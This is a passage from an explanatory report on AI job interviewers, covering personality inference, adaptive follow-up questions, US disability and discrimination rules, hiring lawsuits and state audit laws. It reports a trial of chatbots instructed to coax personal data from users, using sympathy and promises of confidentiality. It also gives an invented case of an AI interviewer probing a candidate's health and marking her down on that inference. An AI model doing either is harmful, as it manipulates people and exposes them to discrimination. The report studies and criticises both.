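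A second model read all 20 conversations and scored the Big Five. Its scores correlated with a standard 50-item questionnaire at between 0.38 for agreeableness and 0.58 for extraversion. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that they put somebody on the same side of the average with probability

P(same side) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

That is 62% for a correlation of 0.38 and 70% for 0.58, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The chats therefore carried information about personality, but an employer who relied on them would misjudge many people.

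Results were worse in a larger study of interviews that were not designed to measure personality. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models the transcripts of 518 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. No trait score correlated above 0.25 with the participants' own questionnaires. At a correlation of 0.25, 58% of people fall on the same side of the average on both measures. The questionnaire had only two items for each of the five traits, which may explain part of the mismatch.

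The scores were nevertheless stable. When Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on the same interviews, the reliability of its scores was at least 0.81 for every trait.

There is little evidence from actual hiring. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) tested a chatbot on 159 people in Serbia and Montenegro in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*. Only 45 were candidates, for two jobs at a bank, and the rest were professionals who weren't applying for a job. The chatbot asked 15 set questions and followed up only if an answer was irrelevant or too short, so it adapted much less than most AI interviewers.

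Across all 159 people, the chatbot's scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.45 for conscientiousness, 0.44 for extraversion, 0.36 for openness, 0.26 for agreeableness and close to zero for neuroticism. The chatbot's agreeableness scores correlated more strongly with extraversion on the questionnaire (0.34) than with agreeableness, perhaps because it gave higher agreeableness scores to talkative people.

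None of the chatbot's scores predicted a person's education or whether they held a senior job, and adding those scores to the questionnaire scores did not improve the prediction. Education and seniority are only rough indicators of ability, and the study did not measure job performance.

The chatbot's scores showed less sign of faking than the questionnaire's. Dukanovic and Krpan matched 33 candidates with 33 similar people who were not applying for a job. On the questionnaire, the candidates rated their own conscientiousness about half a point higher on a five-point scale than the other group did, presumably to impress the bank. The chatbot's scores showed no clear difference between the groups. This could mean that a conversation is harder for candidates to fake. But 66 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and a score that measures a trait poorly would not rise much when people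 exaggerate it. The researchers had also told candidates that the consultant's reports would use the psychometric tests, so candidates may have made less effort with the chatbot.

Dukanovic founded and runs Recrewty, the recruitment technology company that helped build the chatbot and recruited its own clients for the study.

Some employers deliberately infer personality from interviews. According to Dukanovic and Krpan, the recruitment company Sapia.ai uses a language model trained to infer it from job interview answers. That model's scores correlated at 0.37 on average with candidates' measured traits, according to Matšenas and colleagues. An employer who buys such a product at least knows that it scores personality traits, and can ask whether the job requires those traits.

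### Follow-ups for people who undersell themselves

Asking everyone the same questions can also be unfair, because some people leave out skills they have. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* cites LinkedIn's finding that women in the United States listed 11% fewer skills than men with similar jobs and experience. A follow-up question might bring out a missing skill, which software cannot add when it rewrites a modest profile in a more confident tone.

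The system in that paper has two small models. One chooses questions from the fixed bank, and the other estimates the probability f that the person has a particular skill. During training, a simulator plays out what would happen after each possible question, and the first model earns a reward of

Z = 2 × |f − 0.5|

The reward is 0 when the system is completely uncertain (f = 0.5) and 0.8 when it is fairly confident either way (f = 0.9 or 0.1). The first model therefore learns to ask questions that reduce uncertainty, much as if it chose them by expected information gain. Because the reward depends on confidence, not accuracy, the method also needs the second model to be accurate. The researchers train that model on people whose true skills they know.

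More questions will not help if the scoring model misreads modest answers. The system therefore estimates each person's Big Five traits from the text and corrects the skill scores so that their errors are nearly unrelated to those traits. If c is a trait score between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for people who have the skill and 0 for those who don't, the condition is

|average of c × (f − y)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small limit, here 0.01. In an invented example, half the candidates are outgoing (c = 1) and half are reserved (c = 0). The system overrates the outgoing ones by 0.1 on average and underrates the reserved ones by 0.1. The average error for everyone is zero, so a check for overall bias would find nothing. But the average of c × (f − y) is 0.05, five times the limit.

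In the test, the correction reduced the measured unfairness from 0.048 to 0.002 and raised accuracy from 93.7% to 100%. Only 20% of the people had the skill, leadership, so a program that always answered "no" would have been 80% accurate.

These results provide very little evidence about adaptive questions. The system chose its questions adaptively both before and after the correction, so the improvement came from the correction. The test had no version with fixed questions. All the people were simulated and truthful, and the system asked each of them only two questions. The questions were also unusual, because the program added a skill to the simulated person's profile and a language model wrote the summary such a person might give.

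The correction also depends on inferring personality from text. If the trait scores are as imprecise as those in Zhu and colleagues' interviews, the system may adjust the scores of the wrong people. Because the correction is based on averages, it can also leave an individual modest candidate underrated.

An employer could get some of the same benefit from a fixed follow-up by having the interviewer ask every candidate, after each main answer, "Which other skills did you use that you haven't mentioned?" This would give all candidates, including modest ones, a second chance. An adaptive follow-up might still do better when a candidate's wording hides a skill, such as when they say "we fixed it" about a repair they did alone. To find out, researchers could give both versions to reserved and outgoing candidates with known skills and compare how often the interviewer underrates the reserved candidates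 in each.

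## A trial of chatbots that ask for personal information

A follow-up question that helps a modest candidate mention a skill can also lead them to mention an illness or a child. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how much a chatbot's way of asking affects what people disclose. In their randomised trial, which was not about hiring, 502 adults each chatted with one of twelve chatbots about any topic they liked. The researchers told participants only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. Afterwards, they explained its real purpose and let people withdraw their data.

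The twelve chatbots paired each of four conversational styles with each of three models: Mistral 7B and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. One style used default instructions, while the other three had instructions to collect personal information. The direct style simply asked for it. The help-first style answered the person's request and then asked. The empathetic style did the same and also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

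A program counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers. Participants then rated privacy risk and trust on five-point scales. Zhan and colleagues show the counts and ratings in charts and test the differences between styles, but do not state an average for each style, so this table gives the order:

| Style | Personal details disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Trust | People confirmed to have given false details |
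|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewest, mostly close to zero | Lower than direct or help-first | Higher than direct or help-first | 3 |
| Empathetic | More than ordinary, fewer than the other two | Lower than direct or help-first | No clear difference from ordinary | 4 |
| Help-first | Most, level with direct | High | Lower than ordinary | 17 |
| Direct | Most, level with help-first | High | Lower than ordinary or empathetic | 16 |

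The last column comes from a check of 70 people who said they had given false information. The researchers compared what these people told the chatbot with their profiles on the recruitment site and could confirm 40 cases.

People disclosed their age, hobbies and country most often. They disclosed their health and income less often, perhaps because they were more careful with these details or because the chatbots asked about them less.

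### Why the empathetic chatbot seemed safer

Zhan and colleagues call the empathetic style the most effective, although the direct chatbot collected more information. People gave the empathetic chatbot fewer false details and saw less risk in talking to it. The totals include false details, so the direct chatbot's lead in true information may be smaller than its total lead.

The chatbots using the three collecting styles asked for personal information about equally often, but in 85% of its conversations the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for any. The empathetic chatbot probably got more information than the ordinary one mainly because it asked more often. Sympathy does not seem to have increased the amount, since the direct chatbot got more without it. It may have changed how people felt about the questions.

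The direct chatbot might ask where somebody lived and then press for the city or area. One participant wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." People expressed discomfort in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot, 19% with the help-first one and none with the empathetic one. The empathetic chatbot's follow-ups stayed close to whatever the person had raised, so a personal question seemed like part of the conversation. By contrast, a participant who asked the help-first chatbot for advice on changing jobs expected questions about their skills and was annoyed when it asked for their name and age.

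The trial can't show which part of the empathetic style lowered the perceived risk, because the sympathy, the stories and the promise of confidentiality all came in the same set of instructions. The stories probably helped least, as a few participants found them inauthentic.

### What carries over to a job interview

Employers normally instruct an AI interviewer to assess candidates, and may also tell it not to ask personal questions. The three models in Ghate and colleagues' test rarely broke such a ban outright. The trial's chatbots, by contrast, were told to ask for personal information. They also ran on open models from 2023 and 2024. The largest model drew out more personal information than the two smaller ones, so current models might draw out even more, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

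The trial's ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions to ask for personal details, seldom did so. This is mildly reassuring, but that chatbot was there to respond to people's requests. An AI interviewer has to ask questions, and it may have instructions to follow up on anything unclear.

People are probably less guarded in job interviews too when a personal question fits the conversation. Employers have good reasons to want a warm interviewer that listens and asks relevant follow-ups, but the same qualities made the empathetic chatbot seem safe. A candidate may take sympathy as a sign that an honest answer won't count against them.

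Job candidates also have more reason to answer than people in the trial did. In the two groups where Zhan and colleagues measured response rates, people answered an average of 84% and 88% of the chatbot's requests for personal information, although they would have lost nothing by refusing. A candidate may worry that refusing will look evasive or lower their score. Some people in the trial protected themselves by giving a false name or a vague location, but a candidate has already submitted a resume and could lose the job for lying.

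The researchers gave another 50 people a form that offered a more personalised chat in exchange for optional personal details. Only 24% disclosed anything, compared with more than 90% in each of the same two chatbot groups. The form had a button for continuing without giving any information, and the chatbots did not, so some of this gap may reflect how easy it was to decline.

Zhan and colleagues also point out that only 6% completed the whole form. This is not comparable with an answer rate of 84%, because the form had 15 fields. Someone with an independent 84% chance of filling in each field would complete all 15 only about 7% of the time (0.84¹⁵ ≈ 0.07).

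### Information that candidates are asked for, volunteer or reveal by inference

Personal information can enter an interview in three ways. The interviewer may ask for it, as in "Do you have children?" The candidate may volunteer it in answer to a question about something else. A person or model may also infer it from what the candidate says, for example by guessing their age from the software they learned first. Personality, discussed in the previous section, is usually inferred.

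In this invented example, all three happen within a minute. Leah applies to be a warehouse supervisor, and her resume has a 14-month gap. The AI interviewer has instructions to clarify anything unexplained, so it asks what she was doing between her last two jobs. The question is neutral, and many candidates would say they were studying or looking for work.

Leah doesn't want to seem evasive, so she volunteers that she had treatment for cancer and then stayed at home with her young daughter until a nursery place came up.

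The interviewer says it is sorry to hear that and asks whether she has fully recovered. She replies that she still gets tired but can manage. The interviewer has now asked for health information, and it chose the question because of what she had volunteered.

After the interview, a model scores the transcript using a rubric that includes reliability. It gives Leah a 3 instead of a 4 because of "possible limits on availability". Leah never said her availability was limited. The model inferred it from her tiredness, her daughter or both.

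An instruction never to ask about health or family would have prevented the second question but not the first, and the model could still have used Leah's first answer in the score.

### The United States rule on questions before a job offer

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), an employer may not ask disability-related questions until it has made the applicant a conditional job offer. *Enforcement Guidance* (1995), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces this rule for private employers, defines a question as disability-related if it is "likely to elicit information about a disability". A question with many possible answers, only some of which would reveal a disability, does not count as disability-related.

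By this test, asking Leah about the gap was probably lawful. The EEOC likewise says employers may ask how many days an applicant missed in their last job, because people miss work for many reasons, such as problems with day care. Asking how many days they were sick is unlawful.

Asking whether Leah had fully recovered was probably unlawful. In a similar example in the guidance, an employer may ask an applicant with a broken leg how she broke it, but not whether she expects it to heal normally. The EEOC's *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Disability* also rules out asking about the nature or severity of a disability before making an offer. These restrictions can apply to a past illness because the law also covers a history of disability.

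The interviewer could instead have stated the job's hours and asked whether Leah could work them, which the guidance allows. If an employer reasonably believes that an applicant will need an adjustment because of a disability they have disclosed, it may also ask what adjustment they need. For example, if an applicant for a receptionist job says she needs breaks to take medication for her diabetes, the employer may ask how often she needs breaks and for how long, but not about the diabetes.

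This makes generated follow-ups hard to check one at a time. "What kept you from going back to work sooner?" has many possible answers if the candidate has just described a layoff, but the likely answer is medical if they have just described surgery. The same question could be lawful in one interview and unlawful in another, and a filter that checks each question without the preceding answer would miss the difference.

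According to the EEOC, an employer can't lawfully ask a disability-related question before making a job offer, even if it plans to look at the answer only after the offer. Hiding the answers from recruiters therefore doesn't solve the problem.

If the applicant volunteers a disability in answer to a lawful question, the employer has not broken the rule on questions. It still cannot reject the applicant because of the disability unless the reason is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It must also keep the medical information confidential and share it only with people who need to know. Sending everyone on the hiring team an interview report that includes Leah's cancer treatment would probably break that requirement.

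The way a chatbot scores applicants can also break the law, even if it asks no improper questions. The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022) describes a chatbot that rejects every applicant with a significant gap in employment. If an applicant took that time off for medical treatment, the chatbot may screen them out because of a disability. This is unlawful if they could do the job, with a reasonable accommodation if legally required. The EEOC adds that employers are in many cases responsible for tools that a vendor designs or runs.

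Different rules apply to questions about Leah's daughter. The EEOC's *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Gender* lists children and childcare among topics that are generally not job-related and are problematic under Title VII, the federal law against sex discrimination at work. The EEOC's *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Marital Status or Number of Children* says that asking only women about their children is "clearly discriminatory", and that asking both sexes may still count as evidence of intent to discriminate. In an informal letter, the EEOC explained that the question does not itself violate Title VII, but becomes evidence against the employer if somebody challenges the hiring decision.

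An adaptive interviewer could ask mostly women about childcare even if its instructions never mention sex. This could happen if it follows up whenever a candidate mentions a child, and women do so more often when explaining career gaps.

The test in the 1995 guidance depends on what a question is likely to bring out, so it also applies to questions written by a model, even though the guidance is older than any AI interviewer. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* warns employers not to seek disability-related information unlawfully through hiring technology, and refers them to the 1995 guidance. The EEOC sometimes withdraws old guidance. In October 2026, it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Withdrawing the 1995 guidance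 would remove its examples, but the ban would remain because it is in the ADA itself.

### Whether people know what a model can infer

Candidates could protect themselves better if they knew what their words reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 adults in the United States to read four short texts each and judge which of eight facts about the writer a language model could infer. The facts included age, income, occupation and relationship status. Participants did only slightly better than chance.

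The researchers then told participants which fact the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it while keeping its meaning. The rewrites worked 28% of the time. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Replacing details with something more general or ambiguous worked better.

Candidates would probably find this harder, because nobody tells them which fact to hide and they have to answer in real time. But the texts were synthetic online comments, and people may judge their own words better than a stranger's. The study's eight facts also did not include health.

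In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. The users rated 215 of these inferences. They considered 77% accurate and were mostly comfortable with the inferences, giving an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

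Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for those they found intrusive but not surprising. In explaining their discomfort with the surprising inferences, many participants objected less to what the system had inferred than to how it could have done so.

People's comfort with an inference also depended on who would use it and why. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company would use it to improve future conversations, but 2.58 for use by advertisers and 2.34 for use by other companies' software to act on the person's behalf. Participants found inferences about relationships less acceptable than those about interests. They often objected when the system treated something they had typed for one task as a lasting fact about them. One person had pasted in a description of a job they were applying for, and the tool inferred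 that a detail in it was true of them.

Monteiro and colleagues did not ask about employers. Candidates would probably accept an inference about their programming skill from an answer about programming, since the interview is meant to assess that skill. An inference about their health or family from the same answer would be unexpected and outside the interview's purpose. This is a guess based on a small group of people who knew AI well and had no job at stake.

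### Why deleting a field does not remove the information

An employer can remove a "marital status" box from an ordinary application form and stop receiving the answers, but in an interview the same information is part of a conversation. If Leah's employer deleted the "reason for career gap" field, the transcript would still contain her explanation.

Deleting the word "cancer" from the transcript would not be enough either. The interviewer's question about recovery and her remark about tiredness would still show that she had been ill. The summary in the interview report might also mention the illness in different words. Editing the transcript after scoring would also leave her 3 for reliability unchanged.

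Zhan and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they considered publishing their participants' conversations. They could replace names and addresses with placeholders, but a sequence of dates, jobs and promotions could still identify someone. They decided not to publish the conversations, even though participants had agreed to it.

Wang and colleagues also tested Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, and it prevented the inference even less often than participants' own rewrites did. ChatGPT did better than both, but the researchers had told it which fact to hide. To use it the same way, an employer would have to anticipate every fact that a candidate's answers might reveal.

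Keeping the information out of the interview is easier. An employer that wants to know whether a candidate's skills are up to date can have the interviewer ask that, instead of asking what the candidate did during a gap in employment. Some candidates will mention an illness or a child anyway. When they do, the employer could have the interviewer move on to the next preset question, and exclude the personal part of the answer before the system chooses a follow-up or gives a score.

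## United States lawsuits and notice rules: what candidates must be told

Candidates can finish an AI interview without knowing what happens next or whether a person will see their answers. *Welcome to your job interview. Your interviewer is AI*, a July 2025 New York Times article in The Star, describes Emily Robertson-Yeingst, who spent almost an hour with an AI called Eve while applying for a marketing job at a software company. She asked for details of the next steps, but Eve could not provide them. She never heard back, later saw the job advertised again, and wondered whether the company had used her to train the AI.

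Jennifer Dunn, who was applying for a similar job through a recruiting firm, asked her interviewer at the start whether it was human. It said it was not. It couldn't answer most of her questions about the job, and she hung up before the end. James Gu, a business student who applied through the nonprofit Propel Impact, found an AI interviewer less stressful than a person, felt freer to talk, and got the job. Propel Impact told applicants they could ask its staff questions at any point.

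These are a few people whom a reporter chose to interview, so they can't show how often candidates are left in the dark. They do suggest what a candidate would want to know:

- whether the interviewer is a machine
- which skills or qualities it assesses
- what else it infers, such as personality from a way of speaking
- who makes the decision, and whether that person reads the answers or only the score
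- how to get an accommodation for a disability, correct a mistake or ask for a human interview

The timing of the notice also matters, because an applicant who needs captions has to know before the call that an AI will conduct the interview. In the Philippine experiment, the AI interviewer, Anna, told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision, but only after the call had begun.

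No single US law requires employers to tell candidates all of this. Applicants have therefore brought claims under older laws on credit reports, discrimination and disability. None of the three cases below centers on AI-generated follow-up questions, and no court has yet found that any of the companies broke the law.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI: a score as a consumer report

Eightfold AI sells recruitment software to large employers. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik allege that the company secretly scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025, she applied for two product-manager jobs at PayPal through web pages with Eightfold's name in the address. She did not get an interview for either.

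According to the complaint, the software ranks applicants by comparing their profiles with the job and considering factors such as seniority and resemblance to people who already do the job well. It learned to do this from tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. The plaintiffs allege that employers often reject low-ranked applicants before any person reviews their applications.

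The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 covers more than credit reports. It defines a "consumer report" as a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, among other things, and is used to help decide whether they get credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply such reports to others.

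If Eightfold's score meets this definition, an applicant has rights at several stages:

1. Before getting the report, the employer must tell the applicant about it in a separate document and obtain their permission.
2. Before supplying the report, the agency must have the employer certify that it will follow these rules and will not use the report to discriminate unlawfully.
3. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a description of their rights.
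4. If the applicant asks, the agency must disclose what it holds and where it came from. It must also investigate anything the applicant disputes and correct errors.

The plaintiffs say that Eightfold and its customers did none of this. National Law Review points out that they don't have to prove the score was biased or even wrong, because the claim is about the missing procedure. The FCRA sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. For a hypothetical class of 50,000 applicants with one such violation each, damages would total $5 million to $50 million. The plaintiffs also rely on a California law that gives someone who sues alone at least $10,000, but that minimum does not apply in class actions.

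Eightfold denies that it is a consumer reporting agency. It argues in its motion to dismiss that the FCRA does not apply to software that analyses what applicants provide, for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It has also said publicly that it does "not scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. But Kistler and Bhaumik say Eightfold's own privacy policy describes taking professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Eightfold's denial about its data is unlikely to end the case by itself.

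The defence has a precedent in *Sweet v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn offered employers a search for people who might have worked with an applicant. Several applicants claimed that the results were consumer reports, but the judge disagreed (Mintz, 2015). However, LinkedIn's search only listed possible references, while Eightfold's software allegedly evaluates people, which is closer to the FCRA's description of a consumer report.

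The plaintiffs have lost one source of support. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that administers the FCRA, said in published guidance that a company could count as a consumer reporting agency if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. The bureau rescinded the guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw notes. The law itself did not change, so a court can still reach the same conclusion.

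The case against Eightfold began in a California state court in January 2026 and later moved to federal court, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In July, Eightfold was still seeking dismissal. It argued in a brief that it neither compiles dossiers from third parties nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). On October 1, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the consumer-report question as undecided.

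### Would an interview report count?

Eightfold also sells an AI interviewer, and the complaint cites its product page in a footnote, but the claims concern the score that Eightfold gives to applications. Like that score, an interview report evaluates the candidate, and a vendor sells it to an employer that uses it to choose who advances. A rating for reliability or soft skills probably bears on "personal characteristics" at least as clearly as a score based on job titles does.

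The main difficulty in applying the FCRA is its exemption for reports that contain only information about the reporter's own "transactions or experiences" with the person. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) discusses this exemption. A vendor could argue that its report describes only its own experience of interviewing the candidate. The candidate could reply that a reliability score of 3 is a judgement, not an experience. That reply would be stronger if the vendor had added information from the candidate's resume or online profiles. An employer that runs its own AI interviewer, with no vendor producing the report, would probably fall outside the FCRA.

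So the theory fits an interview report less comfortably than it fits Eightfold's alleged scores, but a vendor could not safely ignore it.

If the theory did apply, Leah, the invented candidate who explained a career gap by mentioning cancer treatment, would see the phrase "possible limits on availability" before the employer rejected her. She could reply that she had never said this. A candidate whose spoken answer the software had transcribed incorrectly could also ask for a correction.

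Carl, who scored a 3 because he never mentioned the alert he had added, would gain much less. His transcript is accurate, and the 3 is right for what he said. The FCRA lets people dispute incomplete as well as inaccurate information, so he might argue that the report is incomplete because the interviewer never asked what he did afterwards. That would be a bold argument, since the report would contain everything he told the interviewer. He would also have no way of knowing that Nina had received a model answer.

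### Mobley v. Workday: when a vendor is liable for discrimination

*Mobley v. Workday* began in February 2023 and concerns software that screens job applications rather than conducting interviews. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's tools discriminated against applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday sells the software, and its customers do the hiring, so the parties first disputed whether applicants could sue the vendor.

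Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In July 2024, the court dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it was an agent to proceed, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The agent claim rests on the idea that a company can also be responsible when an employer hands it part of the employer's traditional job of choosing staff. On that reasoning, a vendor whose AI interviewer rejects everyone below a cut-off score is more exposed to liability than one that passes transcripts to a recruiter.

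In May 2025, the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at this stage, and did so by alleging that Workday applied one policy to everyone, using its AI to score, sort, rank or screen them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). People aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to BriefGlance's *AI on Trial* (2026).

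A vendor could argue that adaptive interviews have too little in common for a group lawsuit, because no two candidates got the same questions. Candidates could answer that one system chose all the questions, and that its way of choosing them is the policy. The candidates' argument seems better to the extent that the same model and instructions produced every interview, but *Mobley* did not address it.

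Workday has two main defences. It says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. It also argued in January 2026, according to HR Dive, that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, which is when a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had read the law that way. A judge in the district where Mobley sued had rejected that reading in 2017, but Workday argued that a later Supreme Court decision had undermined the ruling.

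The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the additions on June 22, 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes three parts of the ruling. First, California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the conduct from its California headquarters. Second, the plaintiffs can pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Third, Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it through the right procedure.

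The claim about gaps is the one closest to a problem that could arise in an interview. If the plaintiffs win on it, employers will have more reason to check how an AI interviewer scores a gap like Leah's, even if it was lawful to ask about the gap.

Candidates who suspect bias may have trouble getting the vendor's own test results. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and, at least in some circumstances, withhold the results from the people suing it.

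### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed a complaint with state and federal civil-rights agencies for D.K., a Deaf and Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit. When she applied for a promotion, Intuit required a video interview on HireVue, an automated platform. According to the complaint, D.K. asked for a person to provide live captions and Intuit refused. She did not get the promotion, and the feedback she received advised her to practise "active listening".

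Both companies deny the allegations. Intuit says it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue says Intuit did not use HireVue's AI to assess this interview. If HireVue is right, the claim that an algorithm misjudged D.K.'s speech fails, but the claim about captions does not depend on AI.

Speech recognition errors could do more harm in an adaptive interview. In a fixed interview, an error affects one answer in the transcript, but an adaptive interviewer may also base its next question on something the candidate never said. A text chat would suit many Deaf candidates, but it might be harder for someone who is blind or has dyslexia.

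Some accommodations also conflict with questions written on the spot. A candidate with a condition that affects memory or processing speed may ask to see the questions in advance, but an employer using an adaptive interview can send at most the main questions, unless it turns off the follow-ups or arranges a human interview. Candidates need to know beforehand that the questions will adapt so they can tell which accommodations to ask for.

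### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Disparate-impact claims matter for AI interviewers because they don't require anyone to have intended the harm. For example, a system that asks fluent speakers more follow-up questions might disadvantage people from some countries even if its designers never thought about nationality. Under Title VII, which covers race, sex and national origin, an employer generally has to show that a practice with such an effect is job-related and necessary for the business.

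The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority. According to Mills, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued on June 9, 2026, that the EEOC's enforcement guidelines conflict with Title VII. Attorneys general from 14 states replied on September 17 that disparate-impact liability remains valid under state and federal law.

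Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither an order nor a memo can repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, as Mobley has. But they will usually have to find the evidence without help from the EEOC, which can demand records from employers. Showing disparate impact requires results from many interviews, and a rejected candidate sees only their own. Claims like D.K.'s are less affected, because an employer's duty to provide an accommodation does not depend on statistics about groups.

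### Notice and audit rules in four places

State and city rules therefore matter more than they did. The table compares the main rules on what candidates are told and who checks for bias, the two issues raised in *Kistler* and *Mobley*. The last column shows how each rule treats the interview questions themselves.

| Rule | What candidates must be told | Audit or testing | Does it cover the questions? |
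|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | That the employer will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses | Independent bias audit every year, with a published summary | No, only the score or recommendation |
| Illinois, video interview act | That AI may analyse the video, how it works and what it evaluates | No general audit | No, only the analysis of the video |
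| Illinois, 2026 amendment to the Human Rights Act | That the employer uses AI in recruitment or hiring | None | Probably, if they have a discriminatory effect |
| California, civil-rights regulations | No general notice | Optional, but relevant if someone sues | Yes, if they form part of an assessment |
| California, privacy regulations | How the system is used, and how to opt out or get more information | Risk assessment | Only indirectly |
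| Colorado, 2024 AI act (enforcement stayed in April 2026) | That AI is in use and, after a rejection, the reasons | Yearly impact assessment | Only indirectly |

New York City has the most detailed audit rule. Its law applies to a tool that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. It does not cover an AI interviewer that only supplies a transcript, or one whose score a recruiter considers among other evidence without giving it the most weight or letting it override the rest. Covered employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation, but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer a different process.

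For a tool that gives scores, the auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median for everyone, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group:

impact ratio = (share of the group above the median) / (share of the highest-scoring group above the median)

In an invented example, 200 men and 200 women take an AI interview, and 120 of the men and 80 of the women score above the median. Those are rates of 60% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67. The employer has to publish this ratio, but the city's law doesn't set a minimum.

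The audit also can't show what caused the gap. The model might mark women's answers too harshly, or it might mark every answer correctly but ask women fewer follow-ups. These faults need different repairs, though either would give the same ratio of 0.67. An auditor could tell them apart by counting the follow-ups each group received, but the law doesn't require that. It requires results by sex, race and ethnicity, not by age or disability, so the audit would have missed most of what Mobley and D.K. complain about.

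Mills reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, and that the city began proactive investigations and issued its first real fines in 2026. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

Illinois has two rules. The older rule, in force since 2020, requires employers to explain the AI and get consent before it analyses videos that applicants submit. It would not cover a text chat. The newer rule, which took effect in January 2026, is much broader. It requires employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment or hiring, and forbids using it in a way that has a discriminatory effect, which is close to a state disparate impact rule for AI. Because the newer rule covers how employers use AI, not just the scores it produces, a candidate could plausibly use it to challenge a pattern of unequal follow-up questions, but would not learn of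 that pattern from a notice that AI is in use.

California's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems. They expressly cover computer-based tests that use questions to assess applicants, and software that analyses word choice or voice in online interviews. Employers must keep the related data for four years. That should help a candidate who sues obtain transcripts of other interviews, which they would need to show that the system probed applicants unequally. After the June ruling in *Mobley*, applicants in other states may be able to sue vendors that operate from California under its discrimination law.

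California's privacy regulations come closer to giving candidates the information they need. Businesses that already use automated decision-making have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They must then give candidates advance notice, a way to find out how the system reached its result and, with exceptions, a right to opt out. But these duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) calls the state's rules for employers "increasingly complex", and candidates may also find them hard to follow. Another bill, SB 947, which the legislature passed in August 2026, covers firing and discipline, not hiring.

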